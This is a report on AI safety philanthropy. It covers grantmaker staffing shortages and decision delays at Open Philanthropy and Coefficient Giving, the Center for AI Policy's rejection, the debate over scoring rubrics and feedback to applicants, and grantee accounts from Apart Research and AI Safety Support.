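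An early signal could still save a group that started late. If the program officer wrote on 10 April that approval looked likely and a decision would come by the end of the month, the director might reasonably wait. If the officer wrote that approval looked doubtful, the director would give notice on time. Either email would help her more than getting the decision a week sooner but still after the 15th. One former AI safety grantee has gone further and asked funders for hard decision dates.

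### How the funder came to be short of staff

Open Philanthropy staff mostly attribute delays to a lack of staff, and the history of the technical AI safety team supports this explanation. By 2020 or 2021 the program had three grantmakers, Nick Beckstead, Catherine Olsson and Daniel Dewey, and Asya Bergal worked on it half-time. Beckstead, Olsson and Dewey all left for other jobs in 2021, and for a while nobody ran the program as a whole. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, handled the larger grants himself, while Bergal handled the smaller ones, including an open call and a fellowship for PhD students.

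Ajeya Cotra began making technical grants in the autumn of 2022. Within weeks, applications from groups that had lost money in the collapse of FTX took up all her time. She began running something like a normal program in late January 2023 and was still recruiting for it that autumn. She estimated that Open Philanthropy had recommended about $25 million in technical grants in 2022 and a similar amount in roughly the first nine months of 2023, and that the total could double with more staff.

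Those sums were much larger than in the previous several years, even though more people worked on the program then. A few big grants can raise the total while many applicants for small grants wait, so spending is a poor measure of how well staff kept up with applications.

Cotra's team grew slowly. In *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025*, Berger (2025) reported that a search for a senior outsider with technical AI safety experience had failed, and that Peter Favaloro took over the portfolio in late 2024. Open Philanthropy committed roughly $50 million to technical research that year. Berger called this pace "too slow" and wrote that "we're now playing catchup". He attributed it mainly to the difficulty of hiring qualified senior people and to disappointment with what earlier technical grants had achieved. On the second point, he thought Open Philanthropy had been slow to see how progress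 in AI was raising the value of such research.

He made a similar admission about information security, meaning efforts to prevent theft of the files that make up an AI model. Open Philanthropy had recognised early that this work was important, but in recent years no staff member had clearly been responsible for it. Applicants in that area may have had trouble finding someone whose job was to answer them.

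Favaloro had described the problem on the EA Forum before the 2025 call opened. He wrote that technical grantmaking had been "too bottlenecked" by the number of grantmakers for a year or two, and that this number depended partly on whether the organisation could hire technical people. He added that when staff looked for what they were missing, they were surprised by how few excellent projects were ready to fund.

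The shortage extends beyond one organisation. A grantmaker who left Coefficient Giving's governance team in early 2026 estimated that only 30 to 60 people worldwide, in full-time equivalents, investigate and recommend AI safety grants. He spent 20 minutes on the estimate and had little confidence in it. His count rose to 70 to 90 when he included program heads, advisers and people in neighbouring roles. If the field's funders gave away $400 million in 2025, each of the 30 to 60 grantmakers was responsible for an average of $7 million to $13 million. At $1 billion and the same headcount, the average would be $17 million to $33 million.

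A mid-2026 tally of funders lists 70 full-time AI safety staff at Coefficient Giving, which looks inconsistent with the estimate. The tally probably includes people who support or manage grantmaking without investigating grants themselves, and the organisation had been hiring since March.

The former grantmaker regularly saw proposals that plausibly deserved funding wait too long or be rejected outright, mostly because nobody had time to evaluate them properly. Plenty of bright young people apply for jobs, he wrote, but experienced people who can build and manage teams are scarce, and organisations are careful about whom they trust with large sums. He also thought Coefficient Giving had probably made mistakes by hiring too slowly.

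### Long waits and silence

A shortage of staff can easily explain long waits. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a team has 60 proposals waiting and decides five a week in the order they arrived. A new proposal waits 12 weeks. If the team decides six a week, the wait falls to ten. If it still decides five a week but the queue grows by ten proposals every month, the wait grows by two weeks every month. The governance team raised its bar and closed a call. Both steps shorten the queue, but they exclude applicants who would otherwise have been considered.

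But headcount only partly explains the waits. In 2025 a grantmaker on the governance team said that grants were held up because senior staff had to approve them and had very little time. Junior grantmakers therefore had a reason to investigate longer, so that their write-ups would leave senior staff with no questions. Such a team could hire two more junior grantmakers and applicants might still wait just as long. Changing the sign-off rule might help more, and it would add nothing to salaries.

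Berger's account also complicates the explanation. If disappointing results had made Open Philanthropy less keen on technical research, then the team was small partly by choice, and applicants in 2023 waited partly because the funder had ranked this work below other things. Favaloro's remark about the lack of excellent projects also seems to conflict with the former governance grantmaker's account of good proposals stuck in a queue. They worked on different teams, so both could be right. The technical team may also have found few projects because it had little time to look.

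The shortage is a much weaker explanation for silence. Emailing an applicant their application's status and a rough date takes perhaps three minutes. Doing this monthly for 60 applicants would take three hours, which even a badly stretched team can probably find.

Several things explain silence better than lack of time. A program officer often can't give a date because the next step depends on a senior colleague's schedule. Officers also have to write carefully, because a badly worded email from a funder can carry more weight than intended. The former governance grantmaker listed this among the drawbacks of the job. He also found it hard to say no to someone passionate about an idea, particularly when the reason was that his team had no time to consider it. An officer who feels this way may put off the email. Between 2021 and 2022, when nobody ran the technical program, it may not have been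 clear who should reply.

None of these reasons prevents an officer from telling an applicant that there is no news yet. Lightspeed Grants, a funding round run by the organisation behind LessWrong, told everyone within two weeks whether they would receive a quick preliminary grant, according to its organiser. One applicant recalled that the main decisions took much longer than expected, which the organiser disputed, but still praised how well the team had kept people informed. The round paid five evaluators $20,000 each and took about eight months of staff time to give away roughly $10 million. It suggests that a small team can keep applicants informed if it plans for this from the start, though the round was expensive per dollar granted, and a round with a deadline is easier to communicate about than a call that accepts proposals all year.

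It is uncertain whether Open Philanthropy's AI applicants often got no reply. None of the dated cases involves this. The capacity building team committed to warning people about delays, which would have addressed the worst of the problem if staff did so, but no one has published figures on whether they did.

### Waits in 2025 and 2026

The funder has been trying to speed up. In 2025 the governance grantmaker who complained of slow sign-offs also reported that her organisation could now make low-risk technical grants much faster and with less work. She thought it moved fast for a foundation of its size but slowly compared with a start-up or most AI safety groups. In March 2026 Berger wrote that he wanted the organisation to grow without losing its ability to make big decisions quickly. That spring staff worked on a project to speed up grantmaking, and in September the head of AI and biosecurity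 grantmaking announced the looser procedure.

She acknowledged that the team was still understaffed and that staff time was its main constraint. According to Coefficient Giving, the cuts to procedure helped especially with grants "clearly above our bar", which are the proposals staff already like. Borderline proposals from applicants they have never met probably benefit less, since staff need the most time to decide on them.

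The growth in spending doesn't show whether waiting times have fallen. Coefficient Giving committed $352 million to its AI work in August 2026 alone, about as much as in all of 2025. But it has also announced three grants that total almost $300 million: $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation; $68 million for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress; and more than $70 million for the research group Redwood Research. A few officers could have handled those grants while hundreds of smaller applicants waited as long as before.

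Waits for a decision have probably become shorter since 2025 for established groups and for founders whom staff seek out, though a quicker investigation doesn't shorten the legal checks and payment that follow. There is no comparable evidence for people who apply through an open form. The governance call would have been the best test, but it closed before most of the procedural changes.

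## A published rejection letter, and the argument over giving reasons

In 2025 Jason Green-Lowe, executive director of the Center for AI Policy (CAIP), wrote on the EA Forum that his group would have to shut down unless it found more funding within 30 days. That June, in the last of a series of seven posts, he announced that he could no longer pay any staff and published the full text of Open Philanthropy's final email, a rejection letter.

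CAIP was a 501(c)(4) that lobbied Congress for strong AI safety laws. It drafted a licensing law under which independent auditors would evaluate advanced AI systems, and it also drafted smaller bills on cybersecurity and whistleblowers. In two years its staff held about 400 meetings with congressional staffers. A former employee reports that three congressional offices accepted CAIP's edits to their draft bills, but admits that nobody really knows how much difference the group made. The Survival and Flourishing Fund had backed CAIP more than once, but Open Philanthropy had not backed it.

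### The email

Green-Lowe withheld the name of the Open Philanthropy employee who signed the email. After giving the decision, the employee wrote that staff thought highly of CAIP's policy ideas and could see that it was making headway with policymakers. But they had concluded that its "counterfactual impact", the difference it made compared with what would have happened without it, did not clear their "especially high bar" for 501(c)(4) groups. The employee explained that donors have little money for such groups because the tax treatment is worse and the work is more sensitive. Several advocacy organisations were now doing great work, and there were not enough donors for all of them.

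The writer said staff considered CAIP good at developing detailed policy ideas and, to some extent, at educating policymakers and building early grassroots support, all of which an ordinary charity could do. Staff still had doubts about its political aptitude. They found its lobbying record better than they had first thought, but not strong enough.

This argument is coherent. If money for lobbying groups is scarce, it should go to groups that are good at lobbying, and CAIP's strengths lay in work that tax-deductible donations could pay for. Green-Lowe might have concluded that he should move the policy work into an ordinary charity and apply again. But the writer did not suggest this or say whether staff would welcome such an application, and a group so short of money would have found it hard to reorganise.

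The email also shows a little of how staff reached the decision. They thanked Green-Lowe for information he had sent over several months, and their opinion of the lobbying record had improved, so they had evidently looked at it. They had held their main doubt for some time, since the writer called it a "continued sense" that CAIP's strengths did not match its activities. The email gives no evidence for that doubt. Green-Lowe could not tell from it what a politically apt group would have done differently, or how far below the bar CAIP had fallen. He wrote that none of Open Philanthropy's other messages to him were much more detailed.

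### Guesses about the real reason

Staffing may have been part of the reason. According to the former employee, CAIP hired too quickly, put people in roles that didn't suit them and lacked technical expertise. A lack of clear direction contributed to two founding members leaving early. People familiar with the funders told this employee that CAIP had trouble raising money more because of its own shortcomings than because of any general opposition to advocacy. That would fit the phrase about strengths and activities, though the email contains nothing about hiring.

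One forum reader suspected that funders had personally trusted a co-founder with good connections in AI safety, who had left in the spring of 2024, less than a year after the group started. Green-Lowe at first called the departure a possible factor and said he was still confused. When another reader complained that funders trust individuals too much and institutions too little, he agreed and wrote that this summed up the most important part of the story, though he cited no funder who had told him so.

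Under a later post about CAIP's closure, a reader suspected that the funder's leaders were reluctant to pressure AI companies in which people close to them had a financial interest. He then clarified that he meant a subtle bias and thought the leaders sincere. Another commenter pointed out that the Survival and Flourishing Fund had backed CAIP. Someone replied that this didn't explain why no other big funder had, and attributed that partly to CAIP's missteps and partly to most grantmakers' aversion to advocacy about existential risk.

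The refusals influenced people who didn't know the reasons for them. One sceptical reader wrote that he couldn't judge an advocacy group from outside because he didn't know whether it was offending people or crowding out better groups. He relied instead on the fact that funders could also see CAIP's case and still weren't paying for it. Green-Lowe answered that if a funder had named people CAIP had offended, he would probably have accepted its judgment, but without that, both he and the reader had to guess at the reasons.

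### The email and the published criteria

Green-Lowe compared the email with the six criteria Open Philanthropy had published for its AI governance call. He thought the remark about strengths and activities might refer to theory of change or cost-effectiveness, and the one about lobbying might refer to track record. He found nothing in the email about strategic judgment, project risks or scale.

His reading is slightly strict. Political aptitude could count as strategic judgment, and the "heightened sensitivities" of lobbying are a kind of risk, though probably more to donors than to the project. The criteria were also for the governance call, and it's unclear whether CAIP applied through it.

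The more awkward problem for Open Philanthropy is that its main reason for the rejection, the scarcity of money for 501(c)(4) groups, isn't among the six criteria. Staff had described the list as non-exhaustive, so they broke no rule, but an advocacy group could not have learned from it that its legal form would raise the bar. The bar was high, since the former employee searched the public grant listings and found only one Open Philanthropy grant to such a group, Americans for Responsible Innovation, though the listings may omit some grants.

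One major donor, whom Green-Lowe did not identify, gave him a more definite explanation of counterfactual impact. The donor tried to estimate how much good a group's proposed laws would do if they passed, and then asked how close they had come to passing. Green-Lowe couldn't see why this counted against CAIP, because the laws it proposed were less likely to pass than most but would do much more good.

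Green-Lowe and the donor could use the same method and still disagree, as some invented numbers show. Suppose a modest bill would do 10 units of good, and a group raises its chance of passing from 20 to 25 percent. That group achieves 10 × 0.05, or 0.5 units. If a licensing law would do 1,000 units of good, and a second group raises its chance from 0.1 to 0.2 percent, that group achieves 1,000 × 0.001, or one unit, twice as much. But if the second group raised the chance only to 0.12 percent, it achieved 0.2 units, less than half as much as the first. Nobody can tell 0.12 percent from 0.2 percent by looking at a bill that never reached a vote. If Green-Lowe and the donor had had figures to compare, they could at least have found out where they disagreed.

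### How other funders refused CAIP

Four other funders also turned CAIP down, and Green-Lowe described their replies in the same post.

Longview Philanthropy wrote that, based on its other investigations and talks with its most reliable donors, it had more promising opportunities in AI policy than its donors could fund. It thought CAIP was doing good work and would be happy to consider it again, though probably not before the end of the year. Longview gave Green-Lowe no reason specific to CAIP, but it gave him a rough date for reconsideration, which Open Philanthropy's email lacked.

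The LTFF sent a form letter in March 2024, saying it had too many applications to give feedback. When Green-Lowe approached its managers individually, he got three different answers. One thought political advocacy unpromising in general and repeatedly offered to write up his objections, but never did. Another said he didn't know enough about CAIP to have a strong view. A third worried that CAIP was blurring the difference between unreliable AI and AI that deceives people and wipes them out, and that it might give up clarity for political influence. Green-Lowe pointed him to three articles in which CAIP had stated its fears openly, but got no direct response to them.

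| Funder | Reasons in its written reply | Openings for CAIP |
|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | Little money for 501(c)(4) groups; doubts about political aptitude; lobbying record not strong enough | None mentioned |
| Longview Philanthropy | Better opportunities than its donors could fund | Might recommend CAIP later |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Varied by adviser: stronger rivals, the opinions of people in Washington | One round of follow-up questions |
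| LTFF | None; standard form | Hoped to give more feedback in future |
| Macroscopic Ventures | None beyond a discussion with its advisers | None mentioned |

Open Philanthropy gave the most reasons that were specific to CAIP. The Survival and Flourishing Fund did better at letting applicants question the advisers who had scored them. The answers weren't always impressive. One adviser admitted that he wasn't a Washington insider and had mainly deferred to people who were.

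These five replies all went to one group, and the account of them comes from Green-Lowe, whom they disappointed. CAIP was also well known and had been in touch with Open Philanthropy for months, so its email may be fuller than most. Green-Lowe's other evidence suggests this. He spoke to a senior director at the Brookings Institution, a think tank, who had over 15 years' experience in public advocacy and wanted to start an AI safety communications project. The director negotiated with Open Philanthropy for several weeks, then received a refusal without a detailed explanation. He also didn't know what criteria it was using. Green-Lowe also cites Apart Research, a grantee that wanted more feedback from the funder.

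### The case for a rubric

Green-Lowe's proposed remedy comes from his five years at HomeBase, an earlier employer that ran yearly grant competitions for homelessness services in about 30 counties in the western United States. Federal law required a formal procedure. In one example, a housing program could earn up to eight points for providing as many apartments as it had pledged, up to three for enrolling clients in health insurance and up to two for raising their incomes. For criteria that couldn't be measured in numbers, written descriptions set out what would earn each point. Independent judges scored the applications, and HomeBase averaged and ranked the scores and published them.

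He wants AI safety funders to publish something similar, with points for each criterion and an explanation of how to earn them. For advocacy groups, he suggests counting meetings with politicians, positive mentions in the press, endorsements that congressional offices quote in their press releases, and edits to bills, weighted by importance. Staff could still overrule the total if they first wrote down why it was misleading.

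Green-Lowe sees two benefits. Staff would have to check their instincts against their stated values. He quotes an Open Philanthropy employee who wrote in 2011 that people avoid careful reasoning whenever they can. Applicants would also know what to aim for. Green-Lowe wrote that if he had known donors' expectations in 2023, he might well have turned down the work as impossible on the budget they offered.

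If funders published numerical criteria and told applicants their scores, he would accept that in place of an explanation. According to a commenter on another thread, Innovate UK, a British government funder, has up to five anonymous assessors score each bid and sends the bidder their comments as well as the scores, whether the bid wins or loses.

Under such a system, CAIP might have learned, to use invented numbers, that it scored 70 out of 100, that the bar was 80 for a 501(c)(4) and 65 for an ordinary charity, and that it got 8 out of 20 for political aptitude. Green-Lowe would have learned from the total score and the two bars that the same work might be fundable under a different legal form, which he badly needed to know. The political aptitude score would have been less helpful, because it would still be somebody's opinion and he would presumably have asked what it was based on.

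Green-Lowe is less convincing on whether rubrics lead to better grants. He links to several foundations' rubrics and quotes staff at three foundations, but the quotations are mostly about setting clear goals, which a funder can do without a rubric. He doesn't compare the results of funders that use rubrics with those of funders that don't. He also criticises one of his own examples, a disability funder that gives five times as many points for having disabled people in leadership as for showing that a project is needed. He argues that outsiders can correct such a weighting only because they can see it, which is fair, but until someone does, every judge will apply the same mistake.

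He blames the lack of rubrics on inexperience. Going by LinkedIn profiles and official biographies, he found nobody working on AI safety at the five funders who had been a grantmaker at a traditional foundation. The variety of projects eligible for the governance call is a simpler explanation for at least part of Open Philanthropy's choice.

### What a rubric would cost

Green-Lowe estimated that Open Philanthropy could spend at least $600,000 a year on rubrics for AI governance. He assumed that it gives out more than $100 million a year in that area, that foundations typically spend 11 to 15 percent of their giving on administration, and that 5 percent of the administration budget would be enough to design and explain the rubrics. For $100 million in giving, that works out to $550,000 to $750,000, or a couple of full-time salaries.

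The $100 million figure is hard to check against the funder's published totals, which mostly cover technical work and fieldbuilding. But even if the total were $50 million, the cost would be small compared with the grants.

Staff time is a much bigger obstacle than money. Each of the field's few grantmakers already handles an average of perhaps $7 million to $13 million a year, so assigning two of them to work on rubrics would leave their colleagues with another $14 million to $26 million in grants to handle. Green-Lowe would hire new people instead, using headhunters if necessary.

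An LTFF manager replied on LessWrong that very few competent people want to be full-time grantmakers, while plenty would do it ten hours a week. A fund must spend as long assessing a part-timer's judgment as a full-timer's, but gets perhaps a quarter of the work and tends to lose the person sooner. It also can't easily offer high salaries, because people are quick to suspect self-dealing around non-profits. Green-Lowe countered that mainstream foundations have plenty of full-time staff who could assess budgets and performance targets while part-time advisers judged the AI research. His suggestion seems more practical for Open Philanthropy, which already employs full-time grantmakers, than for the LTFF.

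He also argued that rubrics would save more money than they cost. If CAIP was an unnecessary expense, then clear criteria could have saved the field $2 million, enough to cover his estimated cost of the rubrics for more than three years. But the money didn't come from Open Philanthropy. Its rubric might have warned him not to count on its funding, and he could still have accepted a grant from the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

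### Gaming, judgment and micro-dooms

A grantmaker told Green-Lowe that publishing targets encourages grantees to game them. If a funder rewards advocacy groups for the number of meetings they hold, the groups can arrange hundreds of pointless meetings with junior staffers. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being useful once people try to maximise it. Green-Lowe answered that the funder could also score the quality of the meetings, and keep adding factors until the total roughly tracked what it cared about. He thought grantees would rarely find it worthwhile to cheat on a five-page rubric for a $1 million grant, especially when staff could overrule the score.

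He compared this with restaurant inspections, where the easiest way to look as if you have washed the dishes is to wash them. His former field is similar, because the result the funder wants is a person sleeping in a clean bed. But a meeting with a congressional staffer is only a step towards a law, which is itself only a step towards preventing a catastrophe, so advocacy groups could hold many good meetings and change nothing.

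Green-Lowe concedes much of this in the same post. He writes that grantmakers in AI governance can't learn from experience as malaria funders do, because a catastrophe either happens or doesn't, and by then it may be too late to adjust the grants. Staff intuition may be unreliable for that reason, but anyone writing a rubric would also have to guess at the weights. When a commenter objected that funders could measure the progress of advocacy in some detail, Green-Lowe agreed that he had put it too strongly, but wrote that doing so would take deliberate effort.

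80,000 Hours concedes that AI safety grants are often hard to judge, but it counts the campaign that stopped a moratorium on state AI laws among the field's most influential donor-funded work. The result was visible in that case because the moratorium failed. A program officer considering renewals would need to know how much credit each group deserved, which would be harder to determine.

The LTFF manager who had worried about CAIP's message rejected the idea of a rubric. He doubted that any "functional fund in the world" had formalised criteria. Green-Lowe's examples refute this unless "functional" excludes government funders and every foundation he listed. The manager's better argument was that the LTFF deliberately appoints people with different principles, so a single set of criteria would remove some of the disagreement it wants. Green-Lowe suggested that each manager could publish their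 own criteria.

An LTFF investigator scores each application from −5 to +5, other managers may add scores, and the fund approves the grant if the average is high enough. The threshold used to vary between 2.0 and 2.5 and later rose to 2.9. An applicant who learned that their average was 2.4 would know that they had come fairly close, but not why the managers gave those scores.

Another LTFF manager had suggested comparing projects in "micro-dooms", each a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe. A project that cut the risk by 0.01 percentage points would avert 100 of them. He later decided that accurate estimates were too difficult and that grantmakers mostly had to rely on qualitative best guesses, which he believed was the standard opinion among them.

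Green-Lowe replied that rough numbers would still be more rigorous than none, and that a funder should at least be able to estimate the order of magnitude. But one evaluator might think that CAIP's $2 million averted 100 micro-dooms, or 50 per million dollars, while another thinks it averted one, or 0.5 per million. CAIP may be a bargain at the first rate and a waste at the second, and it's hard to see what evidence would settle the disagreement.

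In that case, Green-Lowe argued, grantmakers don't know enough to pick individual grants and may as well fund every plausible project in the best category, which he takes to be advocacy. This doesn't follow, because a program officer may not know how many micro-dooms two lobbying groups will avert and still have good reason to think one of them is better at lobbying. Choosing advocacy over research would also require the kind of estimate he has just said is impossible.

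### Whether feedback is worth a grantmaker's time

Most of the public argument about feedback concerns other funders. The best-known case against giving it is *Some unfun lessons I learned as a junior grantmaker* (Linch, 2022). Linch Zhang had been a part-time guest manager at the LTFF for about four months, and he said he spoke only for himself.

Linch believes that the best grants are far better than the marginal ones, so a grantmaker does the most good by finding and helping more excellent projects. Time spent on rejected applicants takes away from that work. He thinks quick comments rarely change someone's plans for the better and may do harm, because applicants take a funder's passing remarks too seriously. Open Philanthropy has the same worry about its program officers' remarks. In Linch's view, helping someone properly takes several conversations, and even then a rejected project seldom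 becomes one of the best. He was unhappy with this conclusion because he enjoyed giving feedback and considered it a basic sign of respect.

His second, more uncomfortable reason is that most rejections of projects within the fund's remit happen because grantmakers doubt that the applicant can do the work. A weak research applicant might be an excellent manager, but the fund isn't set up to find that out, and few people enjoy hearing such judgments from a funder. In the comments, another participant argued that feedback takes time because grantmakers have to choose every phrase carefully, and perhaps show it to colleagues, in case the applicant takes offence and complains about them for years.

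A staff member of the Future Fund, which FTX's founder financed, made the same point about its 2022 open call. The fund had rejected over 1,600 applications, and he feared that some angry applicants would post badly worded feedback on Twitter or threaten to sue. Even if only one letter in a thousand caused a public row, 1,600 letters would have about an 80 percent chance of causing at least one.

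A former interviewer at Triplebyte, a company that assessed software engineers for employers, replied that such fears had proved much exaggerated there. Triplebyte gave every candidate feedback, however badly they did. Interviewers ticked boxes, such as one for poor use of a debugging tool, and the candidate's email then included prewritten advice on the subject. This added about 30 seconds per candidate. The company could polish each passage once and reuse it, and a worried funder could also have a lawyer check it.

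In 2023 the LTFF received roughly 911 applications and funded 196. Ticking boxes for the other 715 or so would have taken about six hours. Writing carefully to each for an hour would have taken 715 hours, or about 18 working weeks, at a fund whose managers had other jobs. Linch's argument is therefore a strong case against sending everyone a detailed letter, but it is weak against tick-boxes.

Prewritten feedback is harder for a grantmaker to give than it was for Triplebyte. A job candidate can learn to use a debugger from a link and probably won't feel insulted by the suggestion, but "We don't think you can run an organisation" is harder to put in a standard passage. Commenters proposed gentler versions, such as a line about missing expertise or a badly defined project, and several said they would rather have hurt feelings than no explanation. One applicant to EA Funds, the group of funds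 that includes the LTFF, had spent perhaps 50 hours on about four proposals, received only refusals without comment, and intended to apply again. A minute's feedback might have persuaded him to stop or helped him to improve, and either would have saved the fund some reading.

Another option is to give feedback only to applicants who very nearly got funding, and the Future Fund employee could imagine a semi-standard process for this. One applicant remembered the Survival and Flourishing Fund explaining in a rejection, in effect, that the project hadn't ranked high enough among the rejected ones to receive detailed comments. The fund had already ranked its applicants, so this explanation took almost no extra work. The applicant dropped the project in that form and later thought that was the right decision.

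The LTFF would have needed about 72 hours to spend an hour writing to each of the best tenth of the applicants it rejected in 2023. Linch later said he wanted the fund to give feedback to the most promising applicants, but he ranked this below faster decisions. He had once written fairly elaborate comments for an applicant, but colleagues talked him out of sending them.

### Open Philanthropy's position

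The volume of EOIs, which Open Philanthropy cited in its governance call, is a good reason to withhold feedback when staff have seen only a short form, but a poor reason to keep it brief after months of investigation. By then staff have gathered evidence and discussed it with colleagues, and they could often summarize it in half a page in less than an hour. Linch's argument doesn't fit CAIP's case well either, because he was writing about part-time managers who made quick decisions on many small applications.

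Confidentiality may be a better explanation. In a small field, a detailed letter could reveal which former colleague or outside expert had criticised the applicant. Doubts about "political aptitudes" sound like something staff would hear from people in Washington. In that case, vagueness would protect the sources but would also keep the applicant from correcting a mistake. Staff could still have told Green-Lowe how CAIP did on each of the six criteria.

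The head of Open Philanthropy's AI governance team has occasionally explained the funder's choices in public. Posting as lukeprog in *lukeprog's quick takes*, he responded to what he saw as a growing number of misconceptions about which AI projects Open Philanthropy funds and why, but warned that he didn't expect to have much time for comments. One reader asked whether to infer anything from his not mentioning Good Ventures. The reader would have expected him to mention it if Open Philanthropy felt able to recommend right-of-centre policy groups to Good Ventures.

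## Grantees' accounts of contact and renewal

Some Open Philanthropy grantees also wanted more contact and clearer reasons than they received. The fullest account comes from Apart Research, which had been a grantee for more than two years when, in mid-2025, it asked the public for help to stay open.

### Apart Research's appeal

Apart runs weekend hackathons where people with technical backgrounds try out small AI safety projects, and it helps the best participants turn their projects into published papers. Good Ventures' *Apart Research* (2025) records a grant of $161,280 in January 2025 for monthly hackathons and mentions earlier support in December 2022. Open Philanthropy also lists two grants totalling $130,050 for four hackathons, presumably that earlier support. The three grants total $291,330.

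Apart Research (2025) was asking for much more than that on Manifund, $954,800 for 12 months, with nearly three-quarters of it for staff. Its existing money would run out in June. It could continue its research and events for three months with $238,700, but with $120,000 it would have to cut staff and all its programs. At the planned rate of spending, the January grant would have lasted about two months.

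One of Apart's leaders told a Forum reader that Open Philanthropy had not pulled any funding from Apart. Forum readers had wondered whether a big funder had dropped it, and this one believed that Open Philanthropy had withdrawn its support from CAIP and scared off other funders. Open Philanthropy had never supported CAIP. Apart's immediate problem was that the LTFF, which it had confidently expected to fund it again, had turned it down. According to Apart, its application was the second-highest rated of those its LTFF investigator handled, but the fund was short of money and couldn't afford a grant of that size.

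Open Philanthropy had always supplied a minority of Apart's income. Apart had raised about $680,000 from three funders in the previous 12 months, and if that includes the whole January grant, Open Philanthropy's share was just under a quarter. Apart's leader found Open Philanthropy's reluctance to support the group's growth "somewhat hard to decipher". He described limited engagement from its staff since Apart began, and thought Apart had been unlucky with the depth of the reviews it received. He wrote that Apart usually heard funders' doubts after they had decided, when it often had good answers but no chance to give them.

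A misunderstanding about what Apart did may have contributed. The January grant paid for hackathons, and Apart's leader complained that people thought it ran nothing else. Most of its staff time went into the later stages, where participants become researchers. If Open Philanthropy's staff also thought Apart ran only hackathons, they may have seen no reason to fund a team of eight. A half-hour call could have corrected that. But they may equally have understood the later stages well and not thought them worth the money.

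Apart's leader also listed his own group's mistakes. It had assumed its funding would keep rising as it had from 2022 to 2024, and planned its growth accordingly, but the rise stopped in 2025. It had treated good results on earlier grants as a forecast of future ones, and had not kept track of which funders were running short. Its applications contained too few personal stories from participants, which mattered more than it expected. It should have spent more time in San Francisco and London, where it could have answered funders' doubts in person. This is awkward for a funder that takes applications from anywhere, because remote organisations have to pay for travel to get the conversations that local ones get for free.

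He was still grateful to Open Philanthropy, whose small grants he called pivotal. He also thought AI safety funders compared well with the Ford Foundation and Google's charitable arm, where in his experience applicants could wait a year for a reply and get no feedback.

Apart Research survived with fewer staff. After the appeal, it thanked its donors and announced a reorganisation. Its co-founder Esben Kran became chairman and interim chief executive. His main task was to find his replacement while he built a for-profit sister company. By November 2025, Apart had about four full-time staff, half the number budgeted in the appeal. It was running its largest hackathon yet, with over 1,000 participants, and was asking for donations again, including about $90,000 for one more research manager.

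### JJ Hepburn and the manager nobody met

The most quoted description of a failed renewal is about a different funder. JJ Hepburn, who ran the non-profit AI Safety Support until he shut it down, described an acquaintance who got a year's funding, worked hard, reapplied and was refused. He compared this to a job in which the employee never meets the manager. After almost a year, a second manager, who hasn't met the employee either, reads a written report and dismisses them without severance pay.

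Hepburn didn't name the funder in that case. His own group had received money from the LTFF and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. In the same discussion he mostly criticized the LTFF and made no complaint about Open Philanthropy. The comparison fits Open Philanthropy less well because it usually checks in with grantees every six months, but its grantees could quite possibly face a change of manager too. When all three of its full-time technical grantmakers left in 2021, their grantees had to make their case for renewal to someone else.

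He thought certainty mattered more than speed. In his view, an applicant who expects an answer in 30 days and gets it in 35 is worse off than one who expects it in 90 and gets it in 85. He also thought publishing average response times could make things worse. If the median is 40 days and an applicant has waited 45, the reply is not officially late, and the applicant doesn't know whether to send a reminder.

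Hepburn proposed that funders set a hard decision date that they could very easily meet, and prioritize keeping applicants informed over shortening the wait. He said that if he ever applied again, he would set his own deadline and withdraw the application the day after it passed. He also wanted fixed rounds instead of rolling applications. A fund manager objected that rounds would delay some of the best grants, which need a very quick answer, and force the fund to reject others that take a long time to evaluate. Hepburn acknowledged the trade-off and suggested separate funds for the two kinds of applicant.

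Open Philanthropy could keep its calls open all year, without rounds, and still promise each invited applicant an answer by a particular day, perhaps a later one for a complicated proposal. The drawback is that an officer who was still undecided on that day might have to refuse a group they would have funded after another month of investigation. This should happen less often with renewals, because staff already know the group and when its money runs out.

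Hepburn also wanted funders to either fund a project fully or reject it, rather than give it too little and then be disappointed with the result. That advice is harder to apply to Apart. Small grants kept its hackathons going but didn't pay for the rest of the organisation, and its leader evidently still preferred them to nothing.

After Hepburn announced that he was closing, several people told him about their own bad experiences. Some had received funding more than once but had still left the field or stopped applying. He acknowledged that he was hearing more of these stories because of the announcement, so they are a poor guide to how common such experiences are.

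### Good Ventures withdraws from some areas

Open Philanthropy's grantees can also lose funding because of a decision by its donor, Good Ventures. In *An update from Good Ventures*, posted to the forum on 14 June, Berger (2024) wrote that Good Ventures would stop funding some of the work that Open Philanthropy's staff had been recommending. These areas made up less than 5 percent of Good Ventures' yearly giving and less than 10 percent of any one program. By default, it would also not enter new causes in the near term.

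Good Ventures explained that it had expanded too fast and that its leaders lacked the time and energy to engage with so many causes. It apologised to the grantees and took responsibility for the decision, which Open Philanthropy's staff had not made. It said the decision was "not reflective of the value of their work".

That is a kind thing to tell a grantee, but not a useful one. A group can improve weak research, but if it loses money because a donor has too little attention to spare, it can only look for another donor. Neither statement listed the areas, and when forum readers asked for a list, other readers shared what they knew, mostly about animal welfare. Berger gave one example related to AI, research on whether digital minds could matter morally, which his staff had hoped to fund.

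Berger apologised for the surprise and for not having anticipated it better. He also warned that staff would have a higher bar for any grant that might take up much of Good Ventures' limited attention. An excellent, cheap proposal could therefore fail because it was controversial or hard to explain to the donors. The bar in the AI governance call, by contrast, rose because too many people had applied.

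Dustin Moskovitz defended the decision in comments that now appear as anonymous because he has deleted his account. He said his concerns went beyond bad publicity, which many readers had taken to be the issue. He was also short of energy, attention and political influence, and he did not want to fund things he disliked and then have to answer for them. He had first tried to avoid individual grants, but his initial impression of a grant didn't predict well enough whether he would regret it, so he excluded whole areas. He added that he didn't sufficiently trust Open Philanthropy's judgment on these matters.

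Some readers suggested that Moskovitz put money into an independent fund, so that nobody could blame him for its choices. He had once proposed this, but his team told him that critics would hold him responsible anyway. As an example, he said people in San Francisco associated him with a controversial district attorney because he had once made a grant, for unrelated work, to a group that later backed the attorney.

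When a reader asked whether Open Philanthropy could still fund what it considered most effective, Berger replied that individual staff had never made the final decisions, and that they would now face "somewhat more constraints". Oliver Habryka, head of Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs LessWrong, was confident that most staff would call this a huge change. Berger agreed that the change was not trivial but thought "huge" was a matter of judgment.

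The grant statistics can't settle this, because staff have no reason to recommend a group they know Good Ventures will refuse. Such groups therefore don't lower the share of approved grants that go through.

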